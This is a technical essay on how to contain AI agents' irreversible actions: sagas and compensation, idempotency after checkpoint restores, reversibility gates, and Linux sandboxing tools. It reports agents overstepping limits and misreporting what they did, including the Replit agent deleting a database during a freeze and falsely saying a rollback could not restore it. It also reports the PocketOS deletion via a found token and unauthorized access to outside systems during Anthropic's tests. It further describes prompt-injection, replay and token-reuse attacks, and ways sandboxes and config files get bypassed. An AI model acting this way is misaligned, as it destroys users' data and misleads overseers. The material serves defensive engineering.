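When the shop doesn't control a service, the agent can practice on an imitation of it. *AgentOrch* (2026) describes simulated business services that accept the same requests and return the same kinds of replies as the real ones. The researchers tested models on these because live runs would have sent real messages and changed real records.

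Real services are hard to imitate faithfully. *ClawsBench* (2026) describes stand-ins for Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, document and file storage services. The researchers compared the stand-ins' replies with recordings from real accounts, fixed 11 recurring types of bug and documented 65 quirks of the real services. An agent that works with a simpler imitation might fail on one of those quirks in the real service.

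*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a more limited approach at the bank Nubank. When a customer service agent calls a tool that would change something, the test system returns a made-up reply in the right format. Tools that only look up information can use the real service. This let the bank run 100 test conversations in under ten minutes and catch faulty tool calls before they affected customers. But it doesn't test how the real services behave, including their delays and side effects.

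A successful practice run also leaves the real work undone. If the shop's agent creates a code on a test version of the discount service, customers can't use it. Someone has to repeat step D on the real service, which may return a different code or reject the request. The owner could have the harness replay the approved tool calls and replace the test code in the emails with the real one, instead of asking the agent to redo the whole task. This would be reliable if the agent had used a reference such as `$1` for the code, but if it had copied the test code into the text, the harness would have to search for it.

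## What can be done about actions that cannot be held back?

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a live company database on Replit, a service for building and running software online. Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur testing the agent, had declared a freeze on all changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent ran commands without permission and erased records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

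A write layer on Lemkin's computer would have had nothing to capture. According to a press report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit, using Replit's own database, so the records were never on Lemkin's disk.

Replit's rollback feature returns the whole app, including any database changes, to an earlier checkpoint, according to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack. The agent had told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but it did, according to his posts, reproduced by LatestLY. An agent's own account of what it can undo is therefore an unreliable basis for deciding what to do next.

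A similar case in April 2026 involved PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The database was hosted on Railway, which published its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found a Railway access token on the user's machine and used it to send one request that deleted the storage volume. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that PocketOS's backups were on the same volume and that Railway didn't ask for confirmation.

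Railway recovered the database. Its website already delayed such deletions by 48 hours so that customers could cancel them, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. Railway now delays those too.

A write layer wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database either, but a rule against reading the file with the token might have.

Hosts can't reverse everything. After the PocketOS case, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the same help with a deleted set of tables (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). A reply explained that Railway keeps snapshots in case someone deletes a whole volume, but can't roll back a command inside a customer's database unless the customer has backups.

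### Compensation

When an action cannot be undone, a second action can sometimes offset it. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) calls this a compensating transaction. For example, a company that has underpaid someone can pay the difference. Similarly, bookkeepers leave a wrong entry in the books and add another to correct it.

Gray distinguishes actions that a system can undo from "real" actions that it can't, such as dispensing cash. He compares a log to the string that Theseus unrolled as he entered the Labyrinth in the Greek myth. Theseus could undo his entry by following the string back out, but he couldn't use it to undo killing the Minotaur.

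Long database transactions can make shorter ones wait. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses this by splitting a long transaction into a chain of short ones, called a saga, each of which takes effect as soon as it finishes. The database guarantees that either the whole chain finishes or compensating transactions amend the completed part.

Suppose a saga has the steps T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, …, T<sub>n</sub>, and each step T<sub>i</sub> has a compensating step C<sub>i</sub>. If the saga fails after step j, the database runs:

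T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, …, T<sub>j</sub>, C<sub>j</sub>, …, C<sub>2</sub>, C<sub>1</sub>

The compensating steps run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If a program creates a customer account and then places an order under that account, it should cancel the order before it closes the account.

*ACTA* (Chrysanthis and Ramamritham, 1992) points out that the steps of a saga can commit before the saga does. Outsiders can therefore act on a step before the program compensates for it, as with Atomix's bookings.

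The shop can compensate for step D by canceling the discount code. It has no similar way to undo the emails in step E, so the best it can do is send a correction.

Suppose the agent creates a discount code for 50% off instead of 5%, and the owner notices an hour later, after 12 customers have used it. Canceling the code prevents further orders at the wrong price but doesn't change the 12 orders already placed. The owner has to either accept the loss or cancel those orders and issue refunds, which would annoy the customers.

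It would also be better to cancel the code before sending the corrections. The standard order works backwards, so a program would send the corrections first, and customers could keep using the code until it was cancelled.

A more basic problem is that a saga compensates only when a step fails. The discount service accepted the 50% code and the mail service delivered the emails, so nothing would trigger the compensation. Yan's prototype had the same weakness because it rolled back files only after a command reported an error.

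### SagaLLM, STRATUS and Robust Agent Compensation

A programmer can write the compensation for each step of an ordinary saga in advance because the steps are fixed, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Recent systems deal with this in different ways.

SagaLLM asks a language model to plan the whole task first. A person checks the plan, and the model then turns it into a program in which every operation has a compensation. If an operation fails, the program runs the compensations in reverse order.

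STRATUS divides repair work into short transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a separate "Undo Agent" keeps a stack of the actions taken and can reverse them. STRATUS decides whether to keep a change by measuring how severe the system's problems are. This could catch a harmful change even if no command fails, but it needs a reliable measure of severity, and there is no obvious one for the shop's discount code.

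Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe a system that needs no plan. RAC logs every tool call and takes over when one fails:

1. If the error seems temporary, RAC repeats the call.
2. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the job.
3. If that also fails, it goes through the log backwards and runs the compensation for each completed call.
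4. It adds a summary of what happened to the agent's context, and the agent continues from there.

RAC needs a record of which tool compensates for which. A developer can list the pairs, or a tool's supplier can attach a label to the tool. For example, the label on `book_flight` would name `cancel_flight`. If RAC finds neither a list nor a label, it uses a language model to work out the pairs.

If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is dangerous because the actions that matter most have no compensation. In the shop, RAC could report a complete rollback even after the email tool had sent 200 customers the wrong code.

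#### How well they worked

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain agent, the same agent with written instructions on how to recover, and SagaLLM. They couldn't get SagaLLM's published code to run and had to rebuild parts of it, so the scores from their version are weak evidence about the original system.

On simulated customer service tasks, RAC succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs, depending on the type of business, while the plain agent succeeded in 45% to 90%. The rebuilt SagaLLM scored about the same as RAC, but the benchmark also counts a run as successful if the agent properly hands the customer over to a person. On the telecom tasks, RAC finished 99% of the jobs itself, compared with 2% for SagaLLM.

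The researchers also wrote three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. Each system tried each task three times, using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM (rebuilt) | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that break down for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
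| Book flights for three people when the third booking always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight task is the most direct test of compensation, because the agent has to cancel the first two bookings. RAC did best but still failed once. When the researchers repeated the task with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, all four systems failed every time. With only three attempts each, the difference between the models could be chance, but the result gives no reason to expect better models alone to make compensation reliable.

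A system can also run far too many compensations. When the researchers removed the limits on SagaLLM in the second task, it made ten new plans and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. The compensations were simulated, but with real services each one would have been an actual cancellation, possibly with a fee.

### Paying twice after a restore

An agent restored to a checkpoint can repeat payments as well as messages. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob. The transfer succeeds, but the agent crashes before it finishes the task. The harness restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent has no record of the payment, so it pays again, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

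Banks and payment services can ignore a repeated request if it carries the same unique identifier, like the labels in Cordon's outbox. This works when a program repeats exactly the same request. But in the example, the language model generated the identifier itself and generated a different one after the restore, so the bank treated the requests as two separate payments.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on a simulated bank, using Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B. A second payment occurred in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one. Setting the model to always choose its most likely next word doesn't reliably prevent the second payment, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the model's output.

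An attacker could exploit the problem. Suppose Bob controls a service that the agent uses to confirm receipts. He could send a malformed reply that crashes the agent after each payment, and collect another $500 every time the harness restores the agent.

A restore can also bring back a used permission. In another example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to a point when it still held the token and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The attack worked in both attempts when the service checked only that the token was genuine, but failed when the service kept a list of used tokens.

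The researchers found reports of repeated or leftover side effects in all 12 agent frameworks they examined. CrewAI users, for example, reported that emails went out again.

#### Keeping a record of effects

The simplest remedy is to have the harness, rather than the model, create the identifier. The harness can calculate it from the task, the tool's name and the call's settings, so repeating the same call produces the same identifier. However, the identifier changes if the agent words the payment's description differently the second time. And if the owner wants to pay Bob $500 twice in one task, the bank will ignore the second payment.

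Zheng and colleagues propose a more flexible method, ACRFence, which keeps a log of irreversible calls outside the agent's saved state. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log:

- If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the saved reply and doesn't repeat the action. A new identifier doesn't matter, as long as the amount and the recipient match.
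- If the call differs in a way that matters, such as a new recipient, ACRFence blocks it and shows the earlier call. The agent can continue only by explicitly starting a new branch of work.
- If the call would reuse a spent token, ACRFence warns the agent beforehand.

In the shop, this would prevent a restored agent from emailing the same 200 customers again, even if it reworded the message slightly. But the researchers haven't built ACRFence, and the model that compares the calls could make mistakes or be tricked. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) extends the idea with a formal specification of what should happen when an agent resumes, tests of five frameworks, and a repair that works where the framework saves and loads its checkpoints.

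### When the confirmation gets lost

An agent can repeat an action even if nothing has been restored. If a payment goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the agent sees only an error and may pay again. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents recover from such faults. They ran each task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a fault, to distinguish agents that couldn't recover from those that couldn't do the task even without a fault.

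The main tests used 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or changing a database's structure. Agents using two recent commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, succeeded in 79% of normal runs. When the confirmation was lost and the agents simply tried again, they recovered in only 21% of the cases where the normal run had succeeded. The action happened more than once in 58% of all trials with this retry method.

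The best method depended on when the fault occurred. The table shows how often the agents recovered on four tasks where the researchers could cause a fault at any stage.

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Fault after the change, before the confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Try again with an identifier | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check what happened, then try again if necessary | 77% | 26% | 75% |

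A fault before the change is fairly easy to deal with because nothing has happened yet, so the agent can safely repeat the call. After the change, it helps to check before repeating the call. Faults partway through are the hardest because the agent has to repair a half-finished change. Checking helped with only one of the four tasks. In another, the agent couldn't continue because Git had left a lock file behind and nothing removed it.

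Identifiers seem to make little difference in the table because most of the simulated services ignored them. When Sah and colleagues changed all 12 tasks so that the services recognized identifiers, recovery from a lost confirmation rose from 33% to 97%, and no action happened twice. The shop owner can't make this change, but can check whether a payment or mail service supports identifiers before giving an agent access to it.

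UndoBench measures recovery from faults that the researchers introduced, not from the agent's own mistakes, such as a 50% discount. Such mistakes are probably harder to repair because no error message alerts the agent. The benchmark also didn't compare compensation with the other methods.

### Asking before an irreversible action

If an action can't be held back, offset or safely repeated, the remaining option is to block it unless a person or a rule allows it. This check is called a gate. A gate can limit the number of approval requests by applying mainly to actions that are hard to reverse.

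Waghmare and Sufi divide actions into five classes for this purpose. With help from AI, they used the classes to rate 536 tools from 20 suppliers and collections.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside | Act | 333 |
| Restorable | A saved copy and the authority to put it back, before any outsider sees the change | Act, then notify the user | 31 |
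| Compensable | A known further action with a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Help from a person or outside process, or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the action | Never act without approval | 115 |

More than half of the 203 tools that change something are irreversible, and only 15% are restorable. In the shop, the new price list in step B is restorable as long as the owner has a copy and no customer has seen it. The discount code in step D is compensable while it stays private, and the emails in step E are irreversible.

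The classifier has rules that lower a tool's class for particular uses, such as previewing an edit without making it. It treats a call to any tool it doesn't recognize as irreversible.

The classes alone miss leaks, because reading the secret key in step A counts as having no effect. Waghmare and Sufi therefore added a session rule. Once the agent has read any data, every call that could send data out counts as irreversible unless it goes only to approved destinations.

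#### What the gate would have stopped

The researchers tested the gate on records of 2,158 earlier runs by agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of these, someone had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could identify the action that carried it out.

| When the gate asks | Harmful actions it would have stopped, out of 29 | Requests during 1,209 harmless runs |
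|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before any action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| According to the five classes and the session rule | 29 | 1,904 |

The classes contributed less to the perfect score than they appear to, because all 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the gate stopped 18 harmful actions, the same number as the simple rule of asking before any change.

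The gate also didn't reduce the number of requests for permission, and reducing them was the main reason to sort actions by reversibility. It would have asked about 1.6 times per harmless run, almost exactly as often as the simple rule. In theory, a write layer could help by making more actions restorable, so the agent could take them without asking. But a simulation that assumed the system saved a copy of private files before the agent added to them removed one request out of 1,904. Most of the agents' actions in these runs, such as changing bookings and sending messages, affected outside services rather than files. The benefit should be larger for a coding agent, which works mainly with files.

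A gate also depends on accurate ratings, and people can disagree about those. Sufi reviewed a sample of the tools and gave 148 ratings, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI. Only 75 matched the original ratings, while 67 were stricter and 6 more lenient. The sample included all 31 tools originally rated restorable, but Sufi put only two tools in that class. Part of the disagreement was over whether an outsider might see the change and who would have the authority to reverse it.

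Sufi helped write the paper and saw the AI's suggestions, so this wasn't an independent check, but the low agreement is still informative. Whether an action is restorable depends on who is watching and what copies exist, which a rating attached to the tool can't capture.

#### POLAR

Kang and colleagues take a stricter approach with POLAR, which looks for a way to reverse an action before allowing it. A person first lists how each tool's effects can be reversed. When the agent requests a change, POLAR searches the list for a sequence of steps that would undo it, and checks whether the current records meet each step's conditions.

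Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. A step that fully reverses an action scores close to 1, one that only compensates for it scores less, and an irreversible action scores 0. The score for the whole sequence π is that of its weakest step u:

φ(π) = min<sub>u ∈ π</sub> φ(u)

POLAR blocks an action if its score is below 0.80. Suppose the list gives cancelling a discount code a score of 0.9, because someone might use the code first, and gives an email a score of 0. POLAR would allow step D by itself. If the agent requested both steps together, the combined score would be 0, and POLAR would block them and identify the email as the reason.

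The researchers tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. But the strongest agents usually did worse with POLAR. The score of gpt-oss-120B on the shop tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

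One likely reason is that customers often request actions that can't be undone. A gate that refuses these actions stops the agent from doing its job, and a more capable agent loses more because it would have completed more of those tasks. The scores measure completed tasks, not harm prevented, so they don't show whether the refusals were worth it. POLAR can also ask the user to confirm an action, which would suit the shop better, but the researchers published comparative results only for the version that refuses.

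#### Where to put the gate

A gate inside the harness might not have saved PocketOS. The agent sent a web request from the shell, using a token it had found on the machine, rather than calling a tool with a name like "delete database". A gate that rates tools by name would have treated this as an ordinary shell command. If it had treated every shell command as irreversible, it would have interrupted the user constantly.

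Railway's 48-hour delay works better in such cases because it applies to every deletion request, whichever program sends it. Limiting the token would also have helped. Abdelwahab notes that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single project. The shop owner could look for a discount service with a token that lets the agent create codes but not delete customers' records.

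## Does a write layer confine an agent?

A leaked token does less harm if it has fewer permissions, but a write layer doesn't prevent the leak. In step A, the shop's agent reads a settings file that holds a secret key. Even if the owner later discards every captured change, the agent will still have read the key.

Security engineers distinguish integrity, meaning that nobody makes unwanted changes to data, from confidentiality, meaning that nobody learns what they shouldn't. A write layer protects only integrity, as Liang and colleagues acknowledged for Alcatraz.

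The key can leave the computer in at least two ways. In normal operation, the harness sends the files that the agent reads to the model, which usually runs on another company's computers. Anthropic points out that this happens with or without a sandbox. Any command that can read the key and make a network connection can also send the key out.

An honest agent has little reason to do this, but it may run malicious code or follow malicious instructions. In 21 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the model followed instructions that an attacker had planted, for example in a project file or a web page. They also describe a build that uses a malicious piece of outside code. The code silently reads the user's SSH key, which gives access to other computers, and changes the shell's startup file. A write layer would capture the changed file and show it to the user, but it wouldn't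 show that the key had been read, because reading a file doesn't change it.

Leaks are also harder to notice than missing files. Security researchers reported the cases that users never noticed, which typically involved stolen credentials.

### What confinement needs besides the layer

Controls confine an agent only if every access passes through them. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's own file tools or the local servers that supply extra tools. Anthropic warns that a sandbox rule against reading a file doesn't stop the built-in reading tool, which follows separate permission rules. The shop owner would have to protect the settings file in both sets of rules, or run the whole harness inside a sandbox. YoloFS avoids this gap for shell commands by making its layer the root of their file tree, but it doesn't control the network.

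The owner also has to limit what the agent can read. Claude Code's sandbox limits where commands can write, but it needs extra rules to stop them from reading files elsewhere. One of Anthropic's examples hides the user's home folder except for the current project. This would help protect secrets outside the project, which featured in 13% of the incidents and exploits that Zhong and colleagues analyzed. It wouldn't protect the shop's key, which is in a settings file inside the project folder. As with YoloFS, that file needs its own rule.

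Network access should be as narrow as the task allows. The build script in step C probably needs none, and step D needs only the discount service. But a list of permitted addresses can be too broad, because one address may serve many purposes. Wang and Zheng therefore argue for rules based on the type and path of each web request. With such rules, the owner could let the agent create discount codes but not download the customer list.

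The shop would be safer still if the agent never had the key. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the user's GitHub token, and the agent gets a credential with limited access. The shop could use a similar proxy that adds the secret key to each request for a discount code. The agent could then do step D without step A. This would keep the key secret but wouldn't prevent its misuse, since the agent could still ask the proxy for a 50% code by mistake.

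The last requirement is a limit on resources. A write layer often keeps its private store on the same disk as the base, so an agent could fill the disk without changing any real files. Liang and colleagues suggest a quota on the store, with a warning when a program exceeds it. BranchFS can also set a quota, and a program that reaches it gets the usual error for a full disk. Memory and the number of processes need limits too, because a runaway script can slow the rest of the computer.

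### Landlock, Bubblewrap, containers and virtual machines

Linux has several tools for enforcing these limits. One is Landlock, a part of the kernel that lets a program without administrator rights restrict itself and any programs it starts (Salaün, 2026). The program can add restrictions later but can't remove them. Landlock's rules can cover folders, network ports and signals to other processes.

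Landlock's network rules apply to port numbers, not to particular computers. Port 443 carries most encrypted web traffic, so a rule that opens it for the discount service also opens it for almost every other website. Landlock also can't yet control some actions on files, such as changing their permissions.

Its rules for an OverlayFS layer don't apply to the merged view. Suppose the real files are in `/shop` and the agent works in the merged folder `/agent`. Restricting access to `/shop` would leave the same files readable through `/agent`, so the rules have to cover `/agent` as well.

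A system-call filter, which Linux calls seccomp, can block whole types of request to the kernel. It is useful for blocking calls that an agent should never need, such as those that load kernel modules. But when a program opens a file, it gives the kernel the memory address where the file's name is stored, and the filter can't read the name at that address. It can therefore block a program from opening files in general, but not from opening one particular settings file. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* says that such filtering "isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for people who build sandboxes.

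Bubblewrap changes which files a program can see. Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)* explains that bubblewrap starts with an empty file tree, to which the user adds the folders the program needs. The program can't see any folder the user leaves out. Bubblewrap can also give the program a separate network and a separate list of processes. Claude Code's sandbox uses bubblewrap on Linux. Bubblewrap's documentation says the protection depends entirely on the options that the user or the calling program chooses.

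A container, such as one made with Docker, packages a program with its own files and usually its own network and resource limits, but it shares the host's kernel. A small virtual machine, or microVM, such as one run with Amazon's Firecracker, has its own kernel and virtual hardware.

The table compares these tools with Sandlock. The start-up times are approximate figures from Wang and Zheng.

| Tool | What it can restrict | What has to be free of serious flaws | Start-up time |
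|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock | Folders, ports, signals | The host's kernel | Not given separately |
| System-call filter | Types of system call | The host's kernel | Not given separately |
| Bubblewrap | Visible folders, network, processes | The host's kernel and the chosen options | 30 ms |
| Docker container (without administrator rights) | Files, network, resources | The host's kernel and the container software | 300 ms |
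| Firecracker microVM | Everything outside the virtual computer | The software that runs the virtual machine, and the host beneath it | 100 ms |
| Sandlock | Folders, network destinations, web requests, system calls, resources | The host's kernel and Sandlock's supervisor | 6 ms |

The main difference is how much a serious kernel flaw could expose. In every row except Firecracker's, the confined program makes its system calls directly to the host's kernel, so a flaw there could expose the whole computer. In a microVM, the program makes them to the virtual machine's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel still leaves a second barrier protecting the host. That barrier can fail too, since Liang and colleagues note that virtual machines have had flaws in their emulated devices.

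These tools are also hard to adjust during a task. Zhong and colleagues point out that Docker and Bubblewrap fix the visible folders at the start, and Landlock's rules can only become stricter. If the agent needs another folder, someone has to restart it with new settings. This is one reason users switch sandboxes off.

### How Sandlock combines the limits

Wang and Zheng divide Sandlock's rules by whether they can be decided before a command starts. Rules about which folders the agent may read can be decided in advance, so Sandlock uses Landlock to have the kernel enforce them. Whether a connection is acceptable may depend on its destination, so Sandlock leaves such decisions to its supervisor, which also redirects file writes.

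Suppose the owner allows the agent to connect only to the discount service.

1. Before the command starts, Sandlock looks up the service's internet address and keeps that address for the whole run.
2. When the command tries to connect to something, the kernel pauses the call.
3. The supervisor copies the requested address and checks the copy against the list.
4. If the address is on the list, the supervisor makes the connection from its own copy, so the command can't change the address after the check. Otherwise, it refuses the connection.

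For finer control, Sandlock sends web requests through a local proxy that checks the type of request, the host and the path. The proxy can read encrypted requests only if the command accepts a security certificate from the sandbox. Otherwise, Sandlock can restrict only their destination.

The harness can tighten the rules during a run. For example, installing a package usually requires the network but testing it often doesn't, so the harness can have Sandlock report when the test program starts, then cut off the network for the rest of the run. Cutting off the network provides the protection; Wang and Zheng caution that a program's name is only a hint about what the program does.

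Sandlock can also split a task into stages with different rules. This addresses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. In the shop, the stage that reads a supplier's price list could have no network access, and the stage that contacts the discount service would never see the list. If the list contained a malicious instruction, the stage that read it couldn't send anything out.

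However, Sandlock controls what each stage can access but not what it passes to the next, so a misled first stage could still pass on a wrong price or a misleading message. Someone also has to divide the task into sensible stages, which is hard when the agent decides its steps as it goes.

#### What it costs and how well it works

Sandlock adds a few milliseconds to each command. Beyond that, the main slowdown comes from checking network destinations. A short message and its reply took 55 microseconds when the supervisor handled the calls, compared with 20 without Sandlock. The difference is negligible next to the time an agent spends waiting for the model. Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run a trivial command, and the Redis database ran at only about 76% of its normal speed in Docker. Short messages, however, were as fast in Docker as without it.

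Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted folders and connecting to a computer that wasn't on the permitted list. Sandlock allowed or refused each action as its rules required. The checks confirm that the basic rules work, but they are little evidence of how well Sandlock would resist a determined attacker. Its limits on memory and processes are meant to stop accidental overuse, and Wang and Zheng consider the kernel's own resource controls stronger against deliberate overuse. They recommend a microVM for running hostile programs from many customers on one machine.

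Sandlock won't start if the kernel is too old to support all the Landlock features it needs. Salaün instead advises developers to apply whatever protection the kernel offers, which makes sense for an ordinary program for which any extra protection helps. By default, Claude Code runs commands with no sandbox if the sandbox can't start, though a setting makes it exit instead. For an agent that works near a secret key, not starting is better, because the owner might otherwise rely on a limit that isn't being enforced.

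### A separate machine knows less about the user's computer

Even if a virtual machine confines an agent best, running every task in one is difficult because its copies of the owner's files and programs must be kept accurate. For example, the shop's build script may work on the owner's computer but fail in the virtual machine, or produce slightly different pages, if the two have different versions of an image converter.

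The missing files also make the virtual machine safer. If the owner copies in only the price list, the images and the build script, the agent can't read the owner's email or the secret key. A one-way layer reproduces the computer accurately because it lets the agent read nearly everything. Restricting those reads makes the layer safer but less accurate, like a virtual machine, and programs may fail when they can't find a file they expect. This need not be a big problem for common tools. Wang and Zheng ran Python, `make`, Node and `pytest` unmodified in Sandlock after allowing access to the temporary folders that the tools use.

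Reviewing the work is also harder in a virtual machine. As with Alcatraz, the review tools should run outside the machine, but from there the agent's changes are mixed with those of the machine's own system programs. Docker has no special solution to this, but its free Docker Sandboxes product reduces the copying by syncing the project folder between the host and a microVM. The owner would still want a write layer over that folder to hold the agent's changes for review.

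A separate machine confines an agent only if it is actually isolated from outside systems. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration had left the internet reachable. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

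### Committed files that run later

Even a well-confined agent can affect the rest of the computer through a commit, because some files contain instructions that other programs carry out. Suppose the agent rewrites the shop's build script in a sandbox with no network and no access to the secret key. The owner approves the change and later runs the script from an ordinary terminal, where the sandbox's limits don't apply. The script then has all the owner's rights, so it can read the key, connect to any website and delete files outside the project.

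A shell startup file is riskier than a build script because it runs whenever the owner opens a terminal. Scripts that Git runs automatically and the agent's own settings are also riskier. Anthropic warns that if a sandboxed session can write to Claude Code's configuration, it could add permission rules or automatic commands that take effect outside the sandbox the next time the program starts.

Anthropic's sandbox runtime therefore blocks writes to several such files, including shell startup files and Git's automatic scripts in the main project folder. It doesn't protect every file that Claude Code loads settings from, so users have to add rules for the rest. On Linux, the runtime makes its list of protected files when it starts. Anthropic advises users to review anything new that an unattended session created.

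Blocking works for files that an agent rarely needs to change, but the owner may well want the agent's help with the build script. A write layer suits this case because it can accept the change and hold it for stricter review. Aegis OS uses a fixed set of file names, but it would be more reliable to list every file that the owner's computer runs automatically, plus any script or program the owner runs by hand.

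The review shouldn't rest on how the script behaved inside the layer. Liang and colleagues warn users never to trust a program because it behaved well in isolation, since it may behave differently elsewhere. They advise isolating untrusted software every time it runs, not only during a trial. The shop owner could always run the build script in a sandbox that has no network access, can't read the settings file and can write only to the folder of finished pages.

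Those pages also need a check because they go on a public website, even though they don't run with the owner's rights. If the agent has copied the secret key into one, committing and publishing that page exposes the key to anyone who views it.
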